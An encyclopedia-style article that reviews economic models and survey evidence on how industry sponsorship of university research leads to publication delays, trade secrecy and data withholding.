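# Industry sponsorship and the delay or secrecy of academic research

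## Openness in science and the ways a result can be held back

Industry sponsorship of academic research is support that companies give to researchers they do not employ, mostly university scientists. It can be money, materials, data or computing. In return, the company usually gets an early look at the results and some right to use them. Sometimes it also gets a say in when or whether the researchers publish. Since the mid-1980s, economists, sociologists and physicians have tried to find out how often companies use this influence and what science loses as a result.

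Companies pay for only a small part of university research. In the United States their share was about 6 per cent in the early 2020s, according to the National Science Foundation's yearly survey of university spending; most of the rest came from the federal government and the universities' own funds. *Delay and secrecy*, a 2011 study of German researchers by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, cites figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showing that industry's share had risen in every country since 1980. The rise was steepest in Germany between 1995 and 2007, but the share was still fairly small. Over those twelve years, general funds for universities fell from 26 to 23 per cent of governments' civilian research budgets.

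A national average is a poor guide to any one laboratory, which may get almost all its money from companies while its neighbours take none. Some studies therefore use the industry share, the fraction of a researcher's outside funding that comes from companies. Spending figures also leave out much of what companies give in kind, such as compounds, datasets or computer time.

### The openness norm

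Objections to delaying a paper rest on an idea about who owns a scientific result. The usual starting point is a work of sociology, *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), which lists four rules to which scientists hold one another. They should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, keep private interests out of the work, test claims before accepting them, and treat findings as common property. Merton called the last rule "communism", though later writers mostly prefer "communalism". A plainer name is the "openness norm", the expectation that scientists share their findings fully and promptly.

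Merton argues that because every discovery builds on earlier work, the discoverer has no claim to own it. He keeps the recognition, for instance a law that bears his name. A finding that nobody hears of adds nothing to the common stock, so Merton calls secrecy "the antithesis of this norm" of common ownership. His example of an offender is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish had no sponsor to please and apparently no motive beyond modesty, but the novelist Aldous Huxley still thought him "selfish and anti-social". Any study of sponsorship has to allow for scientists withholding results without a company's involvement.

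Merton inferred the norm of sharing results from scientists' habits and writings, and from their indignation at people who broke it, rather than from a survey. Later surveys support his view that scientists recognise the norm. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) cites work in which over 90 per cent of them did. Whether scientists ever lived by it is disputed.

The conflict between scientific openness and commerce was already clear in 1942. Patents grant exclusive use, and Merton quoted an 1897 United States court decision under which the creator of an invention "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". Some scientists, including Einstein according to Merton, took out patents to keep their work available for public use.

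### Credit for being first

Merton described what scientists expect of one another. In *Toward a new economics of science*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1994) asked why anyone would comply, and treated the norm as one part of a system of pay. Dasgupta and three other economists restated the argument step by step in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti et al., 1996).

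Any number of people can use a research finding without using it up, and a seller can hardly show it to a buyer without giving it away. Markets therefore underfund research, especially basic research, whose uses are hard to foresee. One remedy is to fund researchers through taxes and make their results available to everyone.

That remedy creates a new problem, because the funder cannot see how hard a scientist works. A scientist paid for effort can do little and blame bad luck. Results are easier to check if the scientist shows them to others, so the reward has to depend on published results. It also has to go to whoever publishes first, since a runner-up might have copied the winner. Under this arrangement, called the priority system, scientists gain credit, the one thing they can own, by giving up exclusive possession of the finding. Because only the first to publish is rewarded, research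 alone would be a risky living, so universities also pay a fixed salary for teaching.

The same race gives scientists a reason to keep quiet until they finish. Dasgupta and David saw this tension, and it is central to the philosopher Michael Strevens's account, in which scientists' interests conflict with society's before a discovery and match them afterwards. Heesen replies that most projects break into stages that can each earn credit, so a scientist who wants credit will often do best to publish each stage as it comes. His proof assumes that the credit for a stage is proportional to its difficulty, which is not always true in practice. Sharing can also help competitors. The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser and then lost the race to build one, at least partly because their paper prompted other teams to start work.

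Barba Navaretti and colleagues distinguish "Science" from "Technology" by whether people treat a result as something to publish or as something to earn from, regardless of subject, method or source of funding. A government weapons laboratory that hides its findings belongs to Technology. A patent lies between the two, since the inventor has to publish the invention and gets exclusive use of it for a time. A sponsored project at a university brings both ways of treating results into one laboratory. Dasgupta and David thought that society gains from having both Science and Technology, but warned that the arrangement may be more fragile than people suppose if support for open science declines.

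### What the first patrons paid for

Sponsors once helped to create openness in science, according to David (2001) in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*. He describes a medieval Europe in which nearly everything favoured secrecy. Alchemists hid their knowledge from common people, guilds guarded their recipes, and merchants kept new trade routes to themselves. By the seventeenth century, however, natural philosophers were hurrying to announce their findings.

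David's explanation is based on what princes wanted from the scholars at their courts. Some of it was practical, such as better guns or drained land, and keeping that work secret often served the prince. Much of it was display, and an astronomer could add to his patron's glory only if other people knew of his discoveries. Galileo, for example, named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici, then urged Cosimo II, Grand Duke of Tuscany, to send telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons for themselves.

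When natural philosophy became mathematical, patrons could no longer tell a master from a charlatan, so they left the judging to other mathematicians. A scholar had to show his work to win a reputation among these judges, and from the sixteenth century mathematicians exchanged letters about new techniques, set one another public problems and held open contests. Rivalry between courts also gave scholars more bargaining power. Many European rulers competed for the same few celebrities, and few paid enough to keep a scholar to themselves, so scholars benefited from being widely known.

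David's account is an economist's reconstruction, which fits a theory of contracts to what historians have found about court patronage. The fit is suggestive, but no record shows a prince reasoning in this way. His comparison with imperial China, which had the talent but a single political authority, is one sentence long and adds little support. Still, the argument is useful for thinking about company funding. A patron who pays for renown gains when the client publishes, but most companies that sponsor research are paying for something usable, and they may gain more when the client waits. In a later essay, *The Republic of Open Science*, David (2014) argues that open and proprietary research make each other more productive, so long as the two stay in balance.

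### Four kinds of holding back, and one different thing

Studies of secrecy have not always measured the same thing. Czarnitzki and colleagues asked German scientists whether outside funding had delayed publication or led to a partial or complete ban on it. These three categories are a useful starting point for describing how results can be held back.

Publication delay means that a result comes out later than the researchers would have published it, usually because of a contract. The transistor is an example, although its inventors worked for the company that held back the result. A group at Bell Laboratories made the device in December 1947. The inventors wanted to publish and secure their scientific priority, but the company wanted to understand the device better for its patent applications. Bell kept it secret for about seven months, almost until the inventors' paper appeared.

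A partial publication ban allows researchers to publish a paper but requires them to leave something out. For example, a team might report that a company's coating slows corrosion but omit the recipe, which the company had supplied in confidence. The omission may be trivial, or it may prevent anyone else from repeating the experiment. A total publication ban prevents researchers from publishing anything about the work. If a firm pays a laboratory to test a solvent, the solvent harms the test animals, and the contract makes every result the firm's secret, other scientists will not even learn that a test took place.

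Data withholding is a researcher's refusal to give other scientists data, materials or details, often after the paper is out. It can happen without any contract. Levin, Leonelli and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, interviewed 22 senior British biologists and bioinformaticians, most of whom had publicly backed open science. Even among them, putting data into a public database before publication was controversial, because a rival might use the data to publish first and take the credit. To detect both withholding and contractual bans, a survey has to cover both refused requests and contracts.

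Failing to disclose funding is a separate problem from withholding results. A paper can be published on time and in full without naming the company that paid for it, and a paper that names its sponsor can still omit half the findings. Funding disclosure rules help readers judge published papers, but they don't help when a paper is never published.

### From proposal to submission

Most contractual delays begin in a sponsored research agreement, the contract between a university and a company. The terms of a government grant are largely set in advance. According to Colorado State University's *Sponsored Agreements*, grants often leave little to negotiate, while contracts may need considerable bargaining.

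Contact between a company and a university scientist usually starts with a non-disclosure agreement. At the University of Louisville, where most industry research begins this way, the agreement lets the scientist read the company's confidential plans and decide whether to take part. The scientist then writes a statement of the work and a budget. At Georgia Tech, the university's office sends these to the company after internal approval and negotiates the agreement. If the company insists on its own contract, negotiations can take months. The University of Houston's *Sponsored Research Agreement* page gives a range of four to six months for hard cases, sometimes more. To shorten this stage, the British government offers model contracts, which *University and business collaboration agreements* (2018) describes as optional starting points.

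*Model Collaboration Agreement 3* (2018) requires the university to send the company regular reports with a copy of all the results, and to tell it promptly of anything that looks patentable. The university owns the results, but the company gets a non-exclusive licence to use them and may ask to negotiate for full ownership during the project and for six or twelve months afterwards. By default, staff and students may publish and discuss the work unless the company has served a "Confidentiality Notice".

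Pre-publication review is the sponsor's contractual right to read a manuscript before the authors submit it. The University of Michigan's *Guide and Term Sheet for Negotiating with ORSP*, written by the office that handles its research contracts, sets out a typical American position. The sponsor has at least 30 days to read the draft and can have its own confidential information removed. If it spots a patentable invention, the university can wait another 60 to 90 days for a patent application to be filed. Michigan calls this policy "Review, Not Approve" because the company can comment on and delay a paper but cannot veto it. The university also refuses to treat research results as confidential and keeps the right to name its sponsors.

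With a 30-day review, the longest wait under these terms is about four months. These are opening positions, however, and companies may obtain different terms.

### Why the patent has to come first

The extra 60 to 90 days exist because a patent office grants patents only for new inventions. It compares each invention with everything that was public before the filing date, including the inventor's own articles, conference talks, posters and preprints. A scientist who publishes even a day before filing may therefore lose the right to a patent. Submitting a manuscript to a journal in confidence normally does no harm, so the legal deadline for filing is the day the work becomes public. Contracts tend to put the review before submission because authors cannot control the publication date after that.

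Some countries let an inventor publish before filing for a patent, within a grace period that varies in length. The United States allows one year after the inventor's own disclosure. Japan and South Korea also allow a year, subject to formalities. China allows six months in a few narrow cases, such as disclosure at certain officially organised academic meetings. The European Patent Convention is the strictest, allowing six months only if someone disclosed the invention in evident abuse of the inventor's rights or the inventor showed it at a recognised international exhibition. It gives no grace period for an ordinary journal article. An American university that could safely publish first under US law will therefore still file first if the sponsor wants protection in Europe.

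A patent application can be filed quickly. In the United States an inventor can lodge a provisional application, which fixes the date without the formal claims of a full patent. Under an international treaty, an inventor who files in one country then has twelve months to file in most others and keep the original date. Filing can therefore explain a delay of weeks or a few months, but not easily a year. Bell kept the transistor secret for several months after first applying for a patent on it in February 1948. A company that holds a paper much longer than filing requires probably also wants time to patent improvements, a lead over its competitors, or no publicity for a result it dislikes.

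## Economic models of why sponsors and researchers agree to delay

Scientific credit goes to whoever publishes first, so a researcher who agrees to wait risks losing it for the sponsor's benefit. Economists explain the agreement as a bargain in which the company gives the researcher money, materials or data in return for the delay. Models of this bargain link delay to things that other studies can measure, such as the strength of patents, and help to separate delays that are good for science as a whole from delays that are good only for the two parties. They cannot show how often companies delay papers.

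### A bargain over one paper

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A university researcher has a result that the sponsoring firm can turn into a product. If the paper is published immediately, rivals can copy the idea and the result is worth 60 to the firm. The result is worth 90 if the firm first takes three months to file a patent, and 100 if it stays secret for a year or permanently. Publication is worth 30 to the researcher, minus 2 for each month of delay.

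| When the paper appears | Firm | Researcher | Joint total | Joint total if patents protect little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 60 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| After three months | 90 | 24 | 114 | 89 |
| After a year | 100 | 6 | 106 | 106 |
| Never | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The researcher would prefer to publish at once, and the firm would prefer to wait a year or longer. If the firm can pay the researcher, they will agree on a delay somewhere in between. If a three-month delay is worth 30 to the firm and costs the researcher 6, both are better off when the firm pays the researcher between 6 and 30 to wait. If another nine months would be worth only 10 more to the firm and cost the researcher 18 more, the firm would not pay enough to extend the delay.

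Suppose rivals can easily design around a patent, so the result is worth only 65 to the firm after the three-month delay for filing. The firm then gains 5 from the short delay and the researcher loses 6, so that delay is no longer worthwhile. With a year's secrecy, the firm still gains 40 over immediate publication and the researcher loses 24, so they agree to the year.

Neither party counts the losses of other scientists, who may spend the year repeating the work. If other scientists lose 3 for each month of delay, they lose 36 over the year, and the total for everyone is 70, compared with 90 for immediate publication. At the same monthly loss, the three-month delay under strong patents gives a total of 105, which is better than immediate publication. That delay would do more harm than good only if other scientists lost more than 8 a month.

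### Paying for the right to publish

Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) modeled a general version of this bargain in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*. Before the research starts, a scientist and a firm negotiate the wage, whether to patent, and how much to publish. The scientist wants money and scientific credit, while the firm wants profit and is more likely to face a new rival in its market the more it lets the scientist publish.

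Gans and colleagues assume that the two sides have equal bargaining power and choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. As long as the wage is above zero, that comes to the same thing as maximising the joint total:

bd + Π − k − F(Π − π)

Here d is the amount published and b is the credit the scientist gets for each unit of it. Π is the firm's profit without a rival, π is its profit with one, k is the cost of the research, and F is the chance that a rival enters, which depends on the publication and the patent. The wage does not appear because it only moves money between the firm and the scientist. They agree to publish more until the extra credit no longer outweighs the extra risk to profit. The wage falls by half the value of the credit, so the scientist pays for part of the freedom to publish.

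Four outcomes are possible: secrecy, a patent alone, a paper alone, or a patent and a paper on the same work. In this version of the model, stronger patents lead firms to allow more publication because a patent blocks some of the rivals whom a paper would help. The patent also discloses part of what the paper would contain, so the paper reveals less that is new.

Gans and colleagues offer thin evidence for this. They point out that company scientists publish most often in industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals, but drug companies may publish a lot for other reasons. Their main case is Human Genome Sciences, an American company that published 52 research articles in 1999. The United States tightened its requirements for gene patents in 2001, and from then until 2004 the company published fewer than 40 papers a year. But over the same period its patent filings rose to more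 than 100 a year, from 77 in 1999, which is hard to reconcile with patents having lost their value.

The result also weakens when Gans and colleagues add a second generation of researchers, who may need a licence to the first team's patent. If the first team has published a paper, its successors can learn some of what they need from it and will pay less for the licence. That gives a firm with a patent a new reason to limit publication, so stronger patents may lead to more papers or fewer. The 2013 abstract called stronger protection "likely" to make firms more open. In the journal version, *Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2017) wrote only of when it "might" do so.

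The model is about scientists employed by a firm, whereas a university researcher already has a salary, which the sponsor may be unable to add to. The closest case in the model is a wage of zero, where the firm can reward the scientist only by allowing more publication. A stronger patent then raises the firm's profit, and the scientist receives a share of the gain as freedom to publish. Oddly, a scientist who cares more about credit may publish less in this case, because less publication is enough to give them a fair share of the gains.

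The model in Gans and Murray's *Funding Scientific Knowledge* (2011) is closer to sponsored university research. Funders choose projects and attach conditions on disclosure, and scientists accept or refuse the money depending on their other options and how much they want to publish. The researchers who take company money may therefore be the ones who mind secrecy least. Gans and Murray also warn against assuming that public money always brings openness, since its conditions can produce openness in the short term but less innovation later.

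### When openness lasts

Whether a field stays open depends on more than one contract. Mukherjee and Stern (2009), in *Disclosure or secrecy?*, modelled successive generations of researchers who can disclose their findings or keep them secret. The reward for disclosure depends on what later researchers do, because it comes partly from those who use the finding, while the earnings from secrecy do not.

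Researchers do better by publishing if they expect the next generation to read and build on their work, and by keeping it secret if they expect to be ignored. Mukherjee and Stern show that both open science and secrecy can be equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Where both are possible, society is better off with openness.

Openness is harder to sustain when researchers find it difficult to learn what earlier generations discovered, or when secrecy pays much better than disclosure. Company money tied to secrecy widens that gap. Secrecy can also sustain itself, so a field that has become secretive might stay so after the money has gone, because a lone researcher who went back to publishing would have few successors to build on the work. The theory implies this possibility, but the model includes neither a sponsor nor a delay of a few months.

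### Who directs the research

Sponsors may also want a say in what scientists work on. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, define a university as a place where scientists choose their own projects and methods, and a firm as one where the owner can direct their work. Scientists want extra pay for giving up that freedom. As evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite the economist Scott Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, which found that jobs that let scientists choose projects, or encouraged publication, paid roughly 20 to 30 per cent less.

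In the model, a product needs several stages of research, and each must succeed before the next can begin. Near the end, a large payoff is close, so it is worth paying scientists more to keep all of them on the task. At the start, the payoff is remote and low wages matter more. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if all ten stages succeed. If the last nine have a combined one-in-a-thousand chance of success, completing the first is worth only about $10 million, and the difference between a $100,000 and a $200,000 salary starts to matter. Universities should therefore do the early stages and firms the late ones.

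Research can lose much of its expected value if a firm takes over too soon. In an example with eight stages, the best plan keeps the first three in a university, for an expected gain of 2.08 and a 7.8 per cent chance of reaching a product. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the gain drops to 0.06 and the chance to 4.4 per cent, because the firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage. The loss is so large partly because the example sets academic wages at zero, which lets a university put any number of scientists on a problem.

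In the model, university scientists publish the ideas they keep, but a firm that buys an idea can have them promise not to publish it. The harm from company control comes from higher wages and lost side projects, not from this secrecy. Some of those projects would have opened new lines of research too far from the market to interest a firm. The model implies that company control of sponsored research does least harm when the work is close to a product. A sponsor that pays a university laboratory for early work and leaves its scientists free to choose their methods falls between the model's two cases.

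### Holding back without a sponsor

Researchers also have their own reasons to keep quiet. Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers*, modelled academics competing for a prize that goes to whoever solves a problem first. The prize can be scientific, commercial or both, and the model includes no company. It distinguishes sharing with one colleague from sharing with everyone.

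In the first case, a colleague asks a researcher for something such as a cell line or a dataset. Sending it takes time and makes the colleague likelier to win. All she can gain is a possible favour later, which he will return only if refusing would hurt him more, through damage to his reputation, than the trouble of returning it. She therefore shares if she thinks it likely enough that she will one day need something he has, and refuses if she doesn't expect to or if the field has no norm of returning favours. A bigger prize generally makes sharing less likely. *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) had earlier reached the same conclusion about the prize by treating the situation as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing although both would gain if both agreed.

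A researcher who shares work with everyone before publication, for instance in a conference talk, gets useful comments and perhaps credit for progress so far, but also helps rivals in the audience who have solved other parts of the problem. The speaker gets credit only if whoever solves the problem first acknowledges the talk, and that person will do so only if someone else is likely to notice the omission. When only two researchers are competing, nobody else would notice, so the speaker can expect no credit and will give the talk only if the comments are worth the risk of helping the rival.

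Haeussler and colleagues tested these ideas using survey answers from 1,173 bioscientists in Germany and the United Kingdom. Scientists who saw more competition in their field were less willing to share, whether with everyone or with a colleague who asked. So were those who said patents mattered to their reputation, especially when sharing with everyone. Professors, who usually had tenure, were more willing than junior staff to answer a colleague's request. The share of time spent advising companies made no detectable difference, though advising a company is not the same as taking its research money. The survey also relied on scientists' own accounts of how they behave.

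The survey's finding on patents need not contradict the claim by Gans and colleagues that patents encourage publication. The survey asked about sharing while research is under way, when an early talk can destroy the right to a patent. Gans and colleagues modelled how much a firm lets its scientists publish when a patent can protect it. A scientist could easily say little before filing and publish freely afterwards.

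### Predictions that data can test

Taken with the worked example, the models suggest three patterns to look for in the data.

- Delay should be more common among researchers who get a larger share of their outside funding from companies. A researcher with other funders can turn down a bad contract more easily. There is also a simpler reason, which is that more company projects mean more contracts under which a delay can happen. Czarnitzki and colleagues estimated this relationship for German researchers.
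- Delays should be longer where patents are weak. Companies whose methods are hard to patent and easy to hide, as is often the case in AI, should rely more on secrecy. A survey that only counts delays could miss this, because strong patents also cause delays, but short ones.
- Delay should be greater where researchers have little bargaining power. In the worked example, a firm that could dictate terms would insist on at least a year, even with strong patents, although the two sides together would do better with three months.

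How much bargaining power affects the timing of publication depends on how easily the firm can pay the researcher to wait. If it can pay, a researcher with more bargaining power gets more money for the same delay. Gans and colleagues, whose model has an adjustable wage, note that unequal bargaining power would not change its qualitative results. Bargaining power should affect timing mostly where a grant is fixed or university rules limit what a sponsor can pay.

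A correlation between company funding and delay would not by itself show that the funding caused the delay. Researchers who care little about openness may be more willing to accept company funding, and companies may fund the most competitive fields, where scientists already share less. A fair test has to compare researchers who are alike in these respects, or follow the same researchers as their funding changes.

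### What the models leave out

Gans and colleagues model the amount of publication, and the other models include only a choice between sharing and not sharing, so none treats delay as a length of time. The worked example measures delay in months but assumes that each month harms the researcher equally. In practice, a short delay may do no harm unless another team publishes first, in which case the researcher may lose most of the credit at once.

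The models also largely leave out universities, whose contract offices can rule out some bargains. Suppose a university allows a delay of no more than about four months, as the University of Michigan's opening terms do. In the case of weak patents, the firm and the researcher can then no longer agree to a year's delay, so the researcher publishes at once and the total is 90 instead of 70. But the result is then worth only 60 to the firm. If the study costs the firm 70, the firm will not fund it unless someone else covers part of the cost. A result published a year late may be better than no study.

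The models also assume that both sides know what a result is worth when they make the deal. In practice, they usually sign the contract before the research begins, so a researcher may accept a review clause without knowing whether the paper will contain anything the company wants to hold back.

In all of these models, a company hides a result to keep rivals from profiting from it. None of them covers a company that hides a result because it shows the company's product to be useless or harmful. Such a company would gain from keeping the paper unpublished for good, however strong its patents were.

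## Surveys and interviews with researchers

The economic models leave out companies that hide results they dislike. Researchers can report whether this has happened to them, and whether company funding brings longer publication delays for ordinary commercial reasons. Most of the survey evidence comes from David Blumenthal and a changing group of colleagues, mostly in Boston, who began surveying American life scientists on these questions in 1985. Their early surveys attributed delay and secrecy mainly to sponsors. Later work, some of it theirs, gives more weight to competition between scientists and to universities' own commercial plans.

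### Trade secrets and students

In the first survey, published in 1986, Blumenthal, Gluck and Louis questioned more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 American universities. Biotechnology researchers with company support published more papers, patented more often and earned more than those without it. They were also much more likely to report that their work had led to trade secrets, which are information kept secret to protect its commercial value. Blumenthal and his colleagues did not claim that company money had caused any of these differences.

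In a 1985 survey of 693 advanced trainees at six universities, 34 per cent of those whose advisers had company support felt constrained in discussing their results with other scientists, according to Campbell, Koski and Blumenthal (2004) in *The Triple Helix*. The Scientist's *Student-Faculty Ties Examined* gives a figure of at least 12 per cent for all the trainees, which is consistent because only about 35 per cent had company support, either directly or through an adviser. Trainees on company-supported projects had also published fewer papers, 2.62 on average against 3.67. These results don't show how much of the effect came from the sponsors, since an adviser may want a student to keep quiet for other reasons.

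### Delays of more than six months

Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino surveyed life scientists between October 1994 and April 1995 and published the results in 1996. The scientists worked at the 50 universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research. Of the 3,169 eligible scientists, 2,052 (65 per cent) replied. Among those with company research support, 14.5 per cent said their work had resulted in trade secrets, compared with 4.7 per cent of those without it. About 35 per cent of company-supported scientists had considered commercial factors when choosing research topics, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

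A trade secret does not necessarily prevent publication. A scientist could have reported one whether they left a company's recipe out of an article or published nothing.

Blumenthal (1997) asked researchers about delays in publication. Of the 2,167 who replied (a 64 per cent response rate), 410 said that publication of at least one of their results had been delayed by more than six months in the previous three years, or 19.8 per cent of those who answered the question. They had waited to apply for a patent, negotiate over one, settle a dispute about ownership, protect their scientific lead or slow the spread of undesired results. Most of these reasons can also apply to scientists without a sponsor.

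Because of the survey's six-month threshold, the 19.8 per cent excludes routine contractual delays. Under terms like the University of Michigan's, a sponsor's review and a patent filing together take about four months at most, so a researcher who waited that long would have answered no. The delays it includes are too long for filing alone to explain.

Krimsky (2018) adds that 28 per cent of the 410, or about 115 people, had delayed publication of undesired results. They made up between 5 and 6 per cent of all respondents. Companies may have insisted on some of these delays, but Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues (2014), in *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, point out that Blumenthal's group meant the category to include self-censorship as well.

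The 1997 paper also estimated, after allowing for other differences between researchers, that having a research relationship with a company multiplied the odds of a delay by 1.34. Commercialising one's own research, for instance by patenting it, multiplied them by 3.15. If 18 per cent of scientists with neither tie had delayed a paper, these ratios would imply about 23 per cent for those with a company relationship and 41 per cent for those commercialising their work.

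The larger ratio is partly a result of the survey question, since researchers who don't want a patent cannot delay a paper to file for one. The smaller ratio may understate sponsors' influence. If some researchers start to commercialise their work only after a company begins to fund it, the calculation attributes their delays to commercialisation rather than to the sponsor.

Refusing to share results with other university scientists was less common, at 8.9 per cent. It was associated with commercialising research, working on projects similar to the Human Genome Project and, slightly, with publishing more, but not with having a research relationship with a company. *What, Me Worry?*, a 2021 review, reports that company-funded researchers were twice as likely both to refuse requests and to delay publication, a much stronger claim than the 1997 results support.

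### Geneticists, trainees and gifts

Genetics was a natural field to study further because it was both competitive and close to the market. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported a survey by Campbell and colleagues of 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists. Of the geneticists who had asked another academic for information, data or materials behind a published paper, 47 per cent had been refused at least once in three years. Only 12 per cent of geneticists said they had refused such a request themselves. Their reasons included lack of time and money and the wish to protect their own or their colleagues' future papers.

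Blumenthal later led a survey of more than 1,800 life scientists about what they withhold before publication. The questions covered unpublished information that respondents had kept out of conversations and talks (ScienceBlog, *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers, trainees*, 2006). According to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*, 44 per cent of geneticists and 32 per cent of other life scientists had withheld something. Those who had were more likely to have ties to companies beyond research funding.

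*Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002), which analysed 1,820 members of genetics departments, also found that secrecy was most common among those with a personal stake in a company, such as shares, a board seat or consulting fees. Of this group, 19 per cent usually or always held back unpublished information at conferences, compared with 15 per cent of those whose companies only supported their academic work and about 12 per cent of those with no company ties.

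About 30 per cent of the geneticists surveyed had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in three years. Of those who had, 75 per cent said that protecting their students' ability to publish was a very important reason, and 67 per cent said the same of their own. Agreements with industry sponsors were a very important reason for 21 per cent of those who had withheld results, or about 6 per cent of all the geneticists.

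In 2003 the group surveyed second-year doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, and 1,077 responded. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports that 23 per cent had asked for and failed to get data, materials or other information behind a published study, while 7.9 per cent had refused such a request. About half said that withholding had slowed their own research. The survey does not show how much of this harm came from sponsors.

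*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises a 1990s survey in which 43 per cent of 2,167 life scientists had received a research gift from a company, most often biological materials. Donors could expect the recipient not to pass the gift on. A biologist who receives a cell line on those terms cannot send it to a colleague who wants to repeat the experiment, even if the company funded none of the research.

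### Results that someone did not want

Darren Zinner, then at Massachusetts General Hospital, led a repeat of the faculty survey in late 2006 and early 2007. Almost 2,100 life scientists replied, a response rate of 74 per cent. Twenty per cent had company research funding, down from 28 per cent in 1995. According to Kneller and colleagues, 5 per cent of company-funded scientists reported that a publication had been delayed by more than six months to hold back undesired results, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The hospital also announced, in Medical Xpress' *Industry support of academic life science research may be dropping* (2009), that company-funded scientists were more likely to report publication delays of over six months overall.

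The gap between 5 per cent and 1 per cent is too wide for chance alone to explain, but it is based on few people. If a fifth of the respondents had company funding, 5 per cent of them is about 21 scientists, and 1 per cent of the rest is about 17.

Company-funded scientists also publish more papers, which gives them more chances of a delay. In the 1995 survey they had published 14.6 papers in three years, compared with 10.1 for other scientists. But a difference of that size would raise a 1 per cent chance of delay to only about 1.5 per cent. The kind of research may matter more. In 1995, 36 per cent of researchers in clinical departments had company money, compared with 21 per cent in other departments. Drug tests are much more likely than yeast studies to produce results that somebody would rather not see. So some of the gap probably reflects the kind of research companies fund. The delays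 would be just as harmful, since doctors need the results of drug tests.

The 2006 figures work out at just under 2 per cent of all respondents, funded and unfunded. That is about a third of the 1995 rate, though the two are comparable only if both surveys asked the question in the same way. Zinner's team called withholding "a greater (although perhaps diminishing problem)" for company-funded scientists.

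UVA Health's *Study offers key insights about how industry funding compromises integrity* describes a smaller survey, sent to 1,548 medical researchers at 33 universities, of whom 528 replied. Roughly 230 of them had company-funded trials, and sponsors had asked 30 of these to delay publication, 15 to keep the research secret and 9 to withhold results, according to Science News' *Industry attempts to influence medical care*. The 9 are about 4 per cent, close to Zinner's 5 per cent, although researchers can turn down a request. Because only about a third replied, the agreement between the two surveys may be luck.

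In a 2021 study that Courthouse News covered, Sam McCrabb and colleagues surveyed 104 researchers who run trials on diet, exercise, sexual health and drug use, a field that depends mostly on government money. The most common form of suppression they reported was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable. Company funding is rare in this field, so the study cannot compare companies with governments, but it shows that public funders can also be reluctant to publish unfavourable findings.

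### Secrecy without a sponsor

Zinner's survey also found that rates of patenting and trade secrecy among scientists without company funding had more than doubled since 1985. Landers (2009), in *Drug industry still has many ties to university researchers*, reports that the share of these scientists who had applied for patents rose from 35 per cent in 1995 to 43 per cent in 2006, while the share among company-funded scientists stayed at about 57 per cent. Campbell and colleagues had given 24 per cent for scientists without company funding in 1995. The two reports must be based on different counts, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

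If commercial habits have spread to scientists without industry funding, a narrowing gap between them and industry-funded scientists need not mean that sponsors have become less restrictive. Universities had their own reasons to encourage these habits. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made it easier for them to own and license inventions from federally funded research, and the number of patents issued to American universities rose from 434 in 1983 to 3,259 in 2003.

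In *For Money or Glory?*, Hong and Walsh (2008) tested whether commerce or scientific competition did more to make academics secretive. They compared two surveys of experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists, taken about 30 years apart. Secrecy had increased, most of all in biology, where only 13 per cent of respondents in 1998 felt safe discussing their current work with everyone doing similar research.

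Fear that a rival would publish first had the strongest link to secrecy. Hong and Walsh give the example of the race in the late 1980s to find new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Critics accused the physicist Paul Chu of deliberately writing the wrong element in two manuscripts to mislead reviewers who might be competitors. Chu said it was an honest mistake and corrected it in the final proofs, but others in the field said they would have understood if he had done it deliberately.

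Scientists with company funding were more secretive, but those who collaborated with companies were less secretive. This may be because company scientists who collaborate also want to publish, whereas a sponsor that only provides money is more likely to ask for confidentiality in return. Patenting was associated with more secrecy among mathematicians and physicists, but not among biologists.

Walsh, Cohen and Cho studied a narrower kind of withholding, the refusal of requests for research materials, and found no link to industry funding. That agrees with the 1997 survey, in which refusals were more closely associated with commercial activity than with company research money. A contract sets when a researcher can publish, but it may have little effect on whether she takes the time to send samples to a rival.

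### What the comparisons have in common

The gap between scientists with and without company research money depends heavily on the question.

| What scientists reported | With company research money | Without | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets from their work, 1994–95 | 14.5% | 4.7% | Blumenthal and colleagues |
| Usually or always holding back at conferences, geneticists | 15% | 12% | American Scientist |
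| Delay of over six months to hold back undesired results, 2006–07 | 5% | 1% | Kneller and colleagues |

The gap is large for trade secrets and unwelcome results, in which a sponsor has a direct interest, and small for talk among colleagues. This helps to explain why closely related surveys led to opposite conclusions. Campbell and colleagues wrote of "strong evidence" that industry relationships compromise openness, based on long delays for commercial reasons. The geneticists' survey in American Scientist led to the conclusion that company research funding poses little risk to openness, but it mostly measured how freely people talk about unfinished work. Both conclusions can be right for the behavior each survey measured.

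These surveys cannot show that industry funding caused the gap, because each questioned people only once and could not compare them before and after a company grant. Campbell told Times Higher Education's *Gag on lab talk among friends* that the 1995 results did not establish cause and effect. He thought companies probably sought out productive scientists, and Zinner said much the same in 2009. Productive scientists also have more to lose to rivals, so they might withhold more regardless of who funded them.

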